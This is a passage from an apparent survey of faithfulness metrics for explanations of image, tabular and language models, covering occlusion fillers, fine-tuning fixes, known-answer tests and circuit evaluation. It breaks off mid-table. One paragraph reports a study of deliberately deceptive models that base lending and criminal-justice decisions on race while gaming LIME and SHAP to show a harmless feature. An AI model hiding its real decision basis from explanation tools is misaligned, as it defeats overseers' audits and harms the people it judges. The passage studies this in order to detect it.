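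### Forty ways to remove part of an image

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested the effect of the filler on a larger scale. They combined five fillers, four patch sizes and two versions of the ResNet50 image network into 40 setups for removing part of an image. The fillers ranged from the dataset's average colour to a diffusion model that generated plausible content for the gaps. On 100 photographs, the setups produced 17 different top-first rankings of the attribution methods and 23 different bottom-first rankings.

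To test which setups were reliable, they removed patches at random and averaged the network's probability for its original class over the whole removal process. A high average means the network can still use what remains of the image. The diffusion model gave the highest averages. Patches copied from other photographs gave low ones, even though they were pieces of real images, because they conflicted with the rest of the picture. One version of ResNet50 still gave its original class a high probability when plain patches covered much of the image, probably because its training had included heavily altered pictures. How natural an altered image looks to a person therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a network can handle it.

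The top-first rankings all agreed in the setups with the highest averages, as the first view predicts. The bottom-first rankings, however, were most consistent at middling averages.

Blücher and colleagues explain the difference by how far a good attribution can beat random removal in each test. Let $r$ be the average score under random removal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A top-first curve can average at most $r$ below the random one, and a bottom-first curve can average at most $1-r$ above it. If a diffusion model raises $r$ to 0.8, the bottom-first test can separate good attributions from random ones by at most 0.2 on average. The experiments matched this account: as $r$ rose, the gaps between methods grew in the top-first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the bottom-first test (−0.92). A similar limit may explain why many of the curves nearly overlapped on Food-101.

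Their solution is to subtract one average from the other:

$$\text{symmetric relevance gain}=A_{\text{bottom-first}}-A_{\text{top-first}}$$

where each $A$ is the average score over the removal process. This measure produced only seven different rankings across the 40 setups, and the remaining differences involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. It also reduces a worry about methods that share a filler with the metric. In a test that filled gaps by extending the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filler scored 0.47. Shapley values computed with the average colour scored 0.40, which was still above the best method of any other kind, at 0.35.

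Evaluators who want a ranking that doesn't depend on the filler have good reason to use this measure, but it combines the two removal orders without making them agree. In one of Blücher and colleagues' examples, with gaps filled by the diffusion model, integrated gradients ranked last of three methods when removal started with the most important features and first when it started with the least important.

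### Why the removal orders can disagree on realistic inputs

The loan model shows how this can happen without any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the bank's data include many applicants with every combination of 0 and 1 for income, savings and credit history. Removing a feature then turns the applicant into someone the bank has often seen before. There are six possible rankings of the three features, and two of them matter here:

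| Ranking | Top-first average score (lower is better) | Bottom-first average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, income, history | 0.388 | 0.413 |
| Income, savings, history | 0.413 | 0.488 |

Of all six rankings, the one that starts with savings does best in the top-first test, and the one that starts with income does best in the bottom-first test. As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, this is because savings matter a great deal in a complete application but very little on their own. The symmetric relevance gain is higher for the ranking that starts with income (0.075 against 0.025), so an evaluator who cares equally about both tests should prefer that ranking. The gain doesn't help an evaluator who only wants to know which missing feature would hurt the applicant most.

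Redundancy, as in the guarantor model, has a similar effect. In an additive model, by contrast, a single ranking is best in both tests.

Very good infilling can hide which features the model uses. If two thermometers always give the same reading, a perfect generator would restore a missing reading from the other thermometer. Removing either reading would then leave the output unchanged, and an evaluator couldn't tell which thermometer the model relied on. The evaluator would measure how much information the removed feature adds to the others, as observational Shapley values do.

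Infilling also brings in the assumptions of a second model, which may add another recognisable object. The network's answer could then change because of that object rather than the removal. Liu and colleagues avoid this by generating datasets from known formulas, which let them calculate exactly which values a missing feature could take given the others, but evaluators working with real images or text have no such formulas.

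### Fine-tuning on inputs with random gaps

Instead of making the inputs more realistic, an evaluator can teach the model to handle gaps. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model, which means that they train it a little further. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the whole input.
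2. Take the top features of an explanation and remove a random sample of them, never exceeding that share.
3. Average the fall in the copy's accuracy over many samples.
4. Do the same for the features outside the top group, and repeat for top groups of different sizes.

The gaps used in training are random, so they carry no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned copy of the model can be used for every explanation method. ROAR requires training a new set of models for each method.

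Zheng and colleagues tested the procedure by taking the attributions from one method and making them progressively worse with increasing amounts of noise, usually producing six versions. They then compared how the top-removal and bottom-removal scores ranked these versions. The correlations below have their signs reversed where necessary so that 1 means full agreement. "Random sampling" means steps 2 to 4 without the fine-tuning.

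| Data and original explanation | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random sampling | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensors, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

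F-Fidelity never did worse than the alternatives. But random sampling alone reached full agreement in three of the five rows, so much of the gain came from removing fewer features at a time. Fine-tuning was decisive for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for the boiler data. Ordinary removal already reached full agreement on two text datasets and a dataset of human movements.

These are the largest improvements in agreement from any of the repairs, but the test was easy. The six versions differ only in how much noise they contain, which both scores should detect. Choosing between integrated gradients and occlusion is harder, because each may be accurate about a different aspect of the model. Fine-tuning also means that the evaluator scores the fine-tuned copy, which may have learned to rely on features that the original does not use.

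### Models built to accept missing features

A developer can avoid the problem of scoring a copy by deploying the fine-tuned model itself. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) proposed this for text classifiers in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 datasets. In each batch of training examples, half kept all their words and the other half lost a random share between 0% and 100%. Hase and colleagues had trained on masked text in a similar way, but with a narrower range of removal.

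Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the model could handle masked inputs. They used a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs to compare its internal activations on masked test examples with those on randomly masked validation data. Only models trained with masking consistently passed. When every word was masked, these models matched a rule that always picks the most common class, while ordinary models did worse. Training with masking did not reduce performance on complete texts, but it took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two synthetic reading tasks.

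One test of faithfulness masks the top-ranked words in steps and compares the fall in performance with the fall from masking random words. It recomputes the attribution after each step, because masking one of two redundant words can make the other important.

They do not report whether this training made metrics agree better. They decline to score ordinary models because they consider the scores invalid under masking, so there is no baseline for comparison. The closest evidence is their comparison with a version of ROAR that also recomputes attributions. On sentences from film reviews, both approaches ranked integrated gradients first, the gradient second and gradient times input third. On one of the synthetic tasks, integrated gradients ranked last with ROAR but first with the maskable model, although the three scores there were close, at 92% to 98%.

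Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, compared results before and after a change in training. They trained ResNet50 on images masked in the same ways as the metrics mask them, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Across five datasets and eight metrics, Krippendorff's alpha for consistency across images rose by an average of 0.07, but the changes varied widely. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. Accuracy on bird photographs fell from 76.6% to 73.9%. They left agreement between different metrics to future work, and a more consistent metric could still disagree with the others.

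Maskable models are a good option for a bank or hospital that can choose how to train a new system. They are less useful to an auditor examining a system already in use, because retraining it would change the system being audited.

### Optimising an explanation for the metric

Once a metric is cheap to compute, a developer can search for the explanation that scores best on it. Madsen and colleagues did this with beam search, which builds up an order for masking the words and keeps the most promising partial orders at each step. On the film-review sentences, beam search scored 187%, compared with 171% for masking one word at a time and 106% for integrated gradients. (Scores can exceed 100% because masking the right words can push the model towards the opposite answer.)

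Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, go further and train a second network to produce attributions that score well on insertion and deletion curves. The original image classifier stays fixed. For each training image, the process works like this:

1. The second network gives every pixel an attribution.
2. The program adds random noise to the attributions, picks a random number *k* and keeps only the top *k* pixels.
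3. It fills the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's probability for its original answer.

Choosing a fixed number of pixels is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so Møller and colleagues use a smooth approximation when they calculate the adjustment.

They tested the result, called Ra-NEM, on four image classifiers, scoring it by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.49, compared with 0.42 for RISE, which estimates importance by covering random parts of the image. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on the fourth, VGG16, where it scored 0.40 and RISE scored 0.53. So even direct training does not guarantee the best score, perhaps because the second network has to predict the attribution for a new image without testing it.

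The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the best set of *k* features always belongs to the best set of *k* + 1. Møller and colleagues concede that this is probably unrealistic for many models. The loan model violates the assumption, because the best single feature to keep is income (a score of 0.45) and the best pair is savings and history (0.55). Møller and colleagues also state that the insertion and deletion curves are equivalent if both use the same filler, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least important features first. The usual deletion curve removes the most important first, and in the loan example the ranking that scores best on it differs from the one that scores best on insertion.

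A high score is still informative after this kind of training. If the classifier keeps its answer when it receives only the top 10% of pixels and a blurred background, those pixels are enough for that answer with that background, however the developer found them. But the score is weaker evidence that the attribution will be accurate about other changes to the image. Training can find pixels that work only because of the classifier's odd response to zeros or blur. Search methods seem to have done the same with words in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

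An evaluator can check for this with a test that was not used in training. Møller and colleagues ran several further tests, and Ra-NEM did well. On ResNet50, the smallest share of the image that had to be removed to change the predicted class was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE. On another classifier, Ra-NEM also outperformed RISE and integrated gradients whether the removed areas were filled with noise, zeros or blur. But the training had used all three fillers, and the ResNet50 test filled the gaps with zeros. Filling them with neighbouring pixels or the output of a diffusion model would have been a more independent check.

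## Whether the metrics recognise explanations of known quality

If an evaluator deliberately spoils an explanation, its faithfulness score should get worse. If the score stays the same or improves, the metric is a poor guide to faithfulness, whichever view of the disagreement is right.

The difficulty is knowing which explanation is better without relying on a metric. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that nobody can verify an explanation of a neural network, so nobody can verify that a metric has scored it correctly. Known-answer tests get round this by fixing the relative quality of the explanations in advance. There are three common kinds, and each depends on an assumption:

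| Test | Explanation that should score well | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | One read directly from the model | The metric measures the same quantity as the reading |
| Deliberate damage | The undamaged original | The damage made the explanation less faithful |
| Random floor | One from an established method | The method does better than random numbers |

### Decision trees as an answer key

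A decision tree produces its output by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, so anyone can list the features it used for a particular input. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used trees to test four metrics. The trees predicted a number from images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the correct number depended only on how many circles, squares and crosses the image contained. The study used two sets of 52,000 images, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. For each set, they trained a tree on 50,000 images and scored explanations for the other 2,000.

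To explain an output, they took the pixels on the tree's path from its first question to its answer. They weighted each pixel by impurity, which measures how mixed the training labels are at that question. They regard these explanations as perfect, so they expected every metric to give its best possible score. The averages were:

| Metric | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
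| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC, removing regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that the best result was about 30% from the expected value, although the result of 0.79 is only 21% below the expected 1. They conclude that current metrics are too unreliable for real use.

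They included the black background to limit unfamiliar inputs, because a pixel that an evaluator paints black matches the background. Three of the four metrics did worse on the textured images. The paper describes all four as worse, but AOPC rose slightly. This fits the view that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores, but the two experiments also used different trees. In addition, painting a black pixel black changes nothing, whereas painting over a texture changes nearly every pixel involved and can send the tree down a different path. Nor does a tree process unfamiliar images differently, since it applies the same thresholds to every image.

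A bigger problem is the claim that the explanations are perfect. Impurity describes the training data, while most metrics measure how the output changes for one image. Suppose a tree first splits on whether pixel A is bright. If A is dark, the output is 0.5. If A is bright, the tree splits on pixel B, and the output is 0.8 if B is bright and 0 if B is dark. Of 1,000 training images, 500 have a dark A, 490 have a bright A and a dark B, and 10 have both pixels bright. The variance of the labels is 0.065 at the first split and 0.013 at the second, so A gets about five times as much importance as B. But in an image with both pixels bright, darkening A lowers the output by only 0.3, while darkening B lowers it by 0.8. A metric that measures the effect of removal would therefore correctly give this explanation a lower score.

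The expected values are also doubtful. An image with one square has a label of 0.25, and an empty image has a label of 0. If a tree predicts both correctly, painting the first image entirely black lowers the output by only 0.25, so no explanation could be expected to reach an AOPC of 1.

The problem for infidelity is that impurity-based attributions aren't in the units of the tree's output. All the labels lie between −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree's predictions are averages of labels, so no change to an image can move the output by more than about 1.83. An attribution of zero for every pixel would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4, so the averages of 5.99 and 86 million must come mainly from the sizes of the attributions.

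A tree reliably shows which pixels it read, so an evaluator could check whether metrics rank explanations that name those pixels above explanations that name others. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only the explanations they considered perfect, so their results don't show whether the metrics would rank worse ones lower.

They also describe a problem with classifiers that have a catch-all class for inputs that fit nowhere else. Altering an input in that class usually leaves it there. The score then barely falls whatever the evaluator removes, so even a correct explanation looks unfaithful.

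### Whether a transparent model has one right answer

The model's own formula is a better answer key. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) build models as sums of known parts, some of which combine several features. The loan model has this form. For the applicant, income contributes 0.35, savings alone contributes 0.05, and savings and credit history together contribute 0.40.

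An attribution gives credit history its own number, but the formula has no separate number to compare it with. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm therefore groups the parts that overlap and compares their totals. In the loan example, the attributions for savings and history should add up to 0.45. The Shapley values pass (0.25 + 0.20), and occlusion fails (0.45 + 0.40). Comparing totals avoids having to decide how to divide the shared 0.40, but makes the test less demanding. An explanation that gave all 0.45 to savings, or all of it to history, would pass.

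They used these answer keys to test explanation methods on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. Errors grew for every method as the formulas included more features and more interactions. On the real datasets, they measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two explanations have the same proportions. SHAP's average error was at most 0.05, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. An exact Shapley calculation with a matching baseline always gives the right total for each group, so this answer key suits SHAP. The same approach could test metrics, and the correct values would be in units of the score.

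Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue against scoring explanations by comparing them with a known correct answer. For linear models, benchmarks such as OpenXAI treat the weights as the correct explanation for every input, even though different features may matter for different people. The usual comparisons are also coarse. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers gets a perfect score as long as the first is larger. The same explanation would also get a perfect score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

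These are good objections to particular answer keys, but they don't apply to the exact contributions that Barr and colleagues used in their shuffling test, because a weight multiplied by a feature's value changes from one applicant to the next. Comparing the sizes of the numbers, as Carmichael and Scheirer do, would also distinguish the two models. Neither approach provides an answer key for an ordinary network.

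Rawal and colleagues' alternative, called AXE, needs neither an answer key nor altered inputs. It works as follows:

1. Take the top *n* features of an explanation.
2. Find the *k* records in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those records.
4. Repeat for every input, and report how often the prediction is right.

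One test of AXE used ten models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. The models used lending and criminal-justice data and based their decisions on a protected characteristic, such as race. They exploited the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so that the explanations highlighted a harmless feature instead. AXE gave the correct explanations a higher average score than the misleading ones for all ten models. PGI failed to do so for three models, and PGU for seven.

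The correct explanations in this test are known only for real records. On artificial inputs, the deceptive models may respond to the harmless feature, so PGI may have measured their behaviour on those inputs correctly. AXE has the opposite weakness, because it measures whether a feature predicts the output rather than whether the model uses it. If two thermometers always agree and a model uses only the first, AXE gives an explanation that names the second the same score as one that names the first.

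### Explanations damaged on purpose

An evaluator can damage an explanation by a controlled amount without needing a transparent model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* applies this test to six metrics. The researchers turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per feature, that give the feature's effect at each of its values. They then damaged the curves either by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own, or by shuffling the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but matched them to the wrong feature values. A shuffled explanation of a loan model might assign a low income the effect of a high one.

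They used 13 real datasets, four types of model and four explanation methods. Besides SHAP and LIME, these were partial dependence and accumulated local effects, a related method that avoids unrealistic combinations of features. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, where chance would give 50%:

| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
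|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictor | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The rebuilt predictor is the researchers' own metric. For a new input, it takes each feature's effect from the curves, adds up the effects, and compares the total with the model's output. A result of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative result means always guessing the average output would be more accurate. Shuffling reduced SHAP's average result from 0.80 to −0.42.

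The researchers warn against the simpler method of predicting from SHAP values by averaging the attribution totals of similar records. Completeness fixes each record's total in advance, so invented attributions with the right totals would score just as well. Reading a separate curve for each feature avoids this problem.

Sparseness and complexity did worse than chance at every level of damage. They measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few features, and noise tends to exaggerate some features at the expense of others. Neither is designed to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often list them beside faithfulness metrics, and a reader could easily take a better score to mean a better explanation.

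The result for infidelity is harder to explain. The researchers point out that shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged, which might explain a result near 50%, but infidelity failed to rank the intact explanation first in 65% of cases. A mismatch in units may be part of the reason. The test used small amounts of noise, so infidelity would have compared whole contributions with slopes unless the researchers converted the SHAP values. On a curve that levels off, the largest contributions occur where the slope is smallest, so randomly reassigning them to inputs can reduce the error.

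Passing the test doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It detected the damage because a noisy curve changes sharply between nearby inputs, but an explanation that was the same for every input would get a perfect score without describing the model at all.

Metrics that pass can still disagree about which method to use, so detecting a damaged explanation is evidently much easier than choosing between two methods. Max-sensitivity and the rebuilt predictor each detected more than 93% of the damage at every level, yet their rankings of the four intact methods on the same model had an average correlation of only 0.04. When the researchers pooled the results from all models and datasets, the rebuilt predictor's correlation was −0.24 with max-sensitivity, 0.63 with faithfulness correlation and 0.12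 with infidelity.

The rebuilt predictor is also limited because it only adds up one curve per feature. In the loan model, savings matter much more for an applicant with a long credit history, and separate curves for savings and history can't express this. An explanation that described the interaction correctly would not score any higher for doing so.

The researchers tested these limits on nine synthetic designs that varied the strength of the interactions and the correlation between features. They prove that partial dependence is the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. As expected, partial dependence scored slightly higher than SHAP on all five designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP scored 0.096 higher. The damage test used only the real datasets, so it does not show how interactions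 or correlations affect a metric's ability to detect damage.

The rebuilt predictor also depends on scale. LIME's score rose from 0.54 to 0.76 when the researchers stretched or shrank the curves to fit the model's output. An overseer who only needs to know which features matter most might not care about errors in scale.

An explanation can also predict the model's output accurately without being faithful. Carmichael and Scheirer predicted the output by adding up each explanation's contributions. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between the accuracy of these predictions and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Errors in the contributions can cancel out. For the loan applicant, attributions of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25 have the right total, but each differs from its Shapley value. Cancellation is less likely with the rebuilt predictor because the same curves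 are tested on many inputs, but correlated features could still hide errors.

### Random explanations as a floor

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* begins with an example in which two metrics disagree about explanations for one sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranked LIME last of four explanation methods and word omission first. The other metric, the share of words an evaluator must delete to change the predicted class, ranked LIME first and word omission last. The rank correlation between the two metrics was −0.8.

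To decide which metrics to trust, the researchers propose a measure called diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same output,

$$D(F)=P\big(u\succ_F v \;\big|\; u\succ v\big)$$

This is the probability that the metric ranks $u$ higher when $u$ really is more faithful. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they took $u$ from an explanation method and made $v$ by giving each word a random number. They tested 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The averages were:

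| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (correlation version) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Share of words needed to change the class | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Correlation of importance with the score | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last figures look worse than they are because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so this metric usually gave both explanations the same score. Most of the roughly 90% of comparisons counted as failures were therefore ties rather than wins for the random explanation.

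The researchers recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which needed five runs of the model per explanation, compared with an average of 87 for the two correlation metrics. But the recommendation doesn't help an evaluator when comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree, as they do on the loan model. Both metrics can beat the random floor and still rank the best explanations in opposite orders.

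The test also assumes that explanation methods produce more faithful explanations than random numbers do. The researchers prove that if $u$ is more faithful than the random explanation with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by no more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, a measured diagnosticity of 75% would mean a true value between 65% and 85%. They argue that $\varepsilon$ should be small because the methods use information from the model and random numbers do not, but measuring it would require ground truth about which explanation is more faithful, which is not available.

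Later results were much less favourable. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* found an average diagnosticity of 39.4% for comprehensiveness and 34.9% for sufficiency, using four text datasets and models related to BERT. Both studies used BERT on the two datasets they share, and the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness fell from 75.4% to 40.9% on film reviews and from 74.2% to 41.6% on news.

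The later study used a different set of explanation methods, including two based on attention, and left out LIME and word omission. It also used versions of the metrics that replace negative results with zero, which can create ties. Either difference could explain some of the drop. Diagnosticity therefore depends on the explanations in the sample as well as the metric.

One example suggests that the random floor may sometimes be too high. For an abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLIFT's top words included the drug's name several times, along with common words such as "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied, and deleting it lowered the model's confidence slightly more than deleting DeepLIFT's words did (0.85 against 0.81 on the normalised scale). If the random words did matter more to the model here, comprehensiveness correctly ranked them higher.

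The study proposes softer versions of both metrics. An evaluator sets a random share of the numbers that represent each word to zero, instead of deleting whole words, and the share depends on the word's attribution. Diagnosticity rose to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% for sufficiency. However, the overall size of the attributions also affects the scores. If every word has a high attribution, the comprehensiveness test erases more of the text and the sufficiency test keeps more of it, which can improve both scores. An evaluator would need to check that a better score didn't come simply from larger attributions.

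*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) compared nine explanation methods with three dummy heatmaps: random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. It used 2,000 images from each of two datasets. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel-flipping and selectivity ranked random numbers highly for ResNet50, and a version of monotonicity ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

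However, some dummies are more informative than others. Photographers often put the subject in the centre, so a central blob may cover many of the pixels that the network uses. Random heatmaps scatter the removed pixels over the whole image, which could disrupt a network more than removing one compact area. If so, the high ranking of random heatmaps shows that pixel-flipping scores depend on the pattern of removal as well as the importance of the pixels.

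### Testing whether scores are stable

Hedström and colleagues avoid the need for an answer key by testing a metric's reliability, meaning its consistency, instead of its validity, meaning whether it measures faithfulness. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes changes to the input or to the model's parameters and checks two things:

1. After a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, the metric's scores should stay similar.
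2. After a disruptive change, the scores should change clearly.

They control the strength of a change through the model's predictions, which anyone can check. A metric that always returned the same number would pass the first requirement and fail the second, while one that returned random numbers would fail the first and pass the second.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that pixel-flipping did best of the ten faithfulness metrics in this framework, though not perfectly. Yet Stassin and colleagues found that pixel-flipping ranked random heatmaps highly on one network, and that its ranking of methods depended heavily on the baseline. When they compared black, white and two kinds of random replacement, some rank correlations between the results were below 0.2. For Selectivity, which removes larger patches, the correlations stayed above 0.85.

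Consistency is also weak evidence of what a metric measures. Suppose a metric ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence in its answer. A minor change would leave the confidence almost the same and a disruptive one would usually alter it, so this useless metric could meet both requirements. Damaging the explanation while keeping the input and model fixed would reveal the problem, because the score would not change.

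### From simple models to large ones

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that we should not expect a method that fails on simple additive models to work on networks, which have more interactions. This is reasonable for explanation methods, but a metric's failures on simple models may carry over less well to networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that their trees relied on isolated pixels across the image, while convolutional networks detect local patterns. A metric that removes whole regions could therefore do badly on such a tree but well on a network.

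Success on a simple model is even weaker evidence. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree on the best rationale for a linear model with a single baseline, so a test on such a model can't show how they would behave with redundant features or joint conditions. AttributionLab's hand-built networks allow some nonlinear behaviour, but the metrics closely matched the answer key only when the network could handle the replacement colour.

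Results may not carry over even between networks of ordinary size. Stassin and colleagues found that the faithfulness metrics gave all the methods very similar average ranks on VGG16, but separated them on ResNet50 with the same images. The datasets in the damage test had at most 57 features, so its high success rates may not hold for an image network whose inputs have thousands of pixels.

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the metric on the model under review. The test involves damaging copies of an explanation and scoring them, which requires only the explanation and access to the model's outputs, whatever the model's size. The damage should include small errors as well as obvious ones, because Infidelity detected 96% of the explanations with the heaviest noise but only 76% of those with the lightest, and two competing explanation methods may differ by even less.

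## Whether the problem extends to explanations of language models

Researchers often explain language models with circuits or chains of thought instead of feature attributions. A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Position* (2026) notes growing interest in using chains of thought to monitor models.

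The usual faithfulness metrics for circuits and chains of thought work much like the metrics for attributions. The evaluator alters signals inside the model to test a circuit, or the written reasoning to test a chain of thought, rather than the input.

### How evaluators test a circuit

A language model consists mostly of attention heads, which move information between words, and small networks called MLPs, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them.

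The most studied circuit comes from GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should predict "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that they thought produced this behaviour. To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of the heads outside it and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name:

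$$\text{recovery}=100\%\times\frac{\text{logit(Mary)}-\text{logit(John)},\ \text{circuit only}}{\text{logit(Mary)}-\text{logit(John)},\ \text{full model}}$$

An evaluator can test a circuit by keeping it and removing the rest of the model, which resembles sufficiency, or by replacing the circuit and measuring the damage, which resembles comprehensiveness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the full model may not depend on a circuit that performs well alone, since other components may compensate when the circuit is missing. The guarantor model had the same kind of redundancy.

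The two measures can favour different components in practice. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested groups of attention heads in a Llama model by setting heads to zero. For several languages, one comparison group preserved the most accuracy when it was the only group left, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

Evaluators have three common ways to replace a component's output:

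- **Zero:** set it to zero.
- **Mean:** use its average over many prompts.
- **Resampling:** use its output on another prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Black pixels raised the same problem for image networks. Replacing a component's output with its mean or a resampled output usually keeps the model closer to its normal state. It also preserves information common to every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. A circuit tested with means therefore only has to choose the right name, while one tested with zeros also has to supply that shared information.

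### How small choices change a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an evaluator must make, including which replacement value to use and whether to replace whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the GPT-2 circuit had a recovery of 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of whole components, median recovery was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Replacing signals with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and replacing signals at every word position gave lower scores than replacing them only at the positions the circuit left out.

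The measured recovery even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives a recovery of 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found a substantial difference in the same direction on the real circuit. Recovery also varied greatly between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model differ on many prompts.

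Tests of faithfulness can disagree even when a model's mechanism is known. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a short program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to locate each character in the sequence. The circuit needs this connection if the test replaces the information with zeros, which destroys it, but not if the test resamples it from another input, because positions are the same in every input.

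An earlier study tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling against the circuit required when activations are replaced with zeros, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead tested them against the circuit required under resampling, all three found it perfectly. This favours the view that metrics measure different things, since each reference circuit is correct for its own replacement method.

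### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score would pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks on pretrained language models and ten on small models built with known mechanisms. Some of the circuits came from randomly swapping parts of a known circuit, and others came from four search algorithms. The comparison worked like this:

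1. Score each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities match the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
2. On 100 new prompts, use resampling to measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. (One task, which asks for a later year, instead counts valid answers.)
3. Count a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

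The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the circuits that each algorithm found in the pretrained models. The brackets give the average loss on the new prompts, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

| Search algorithm | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
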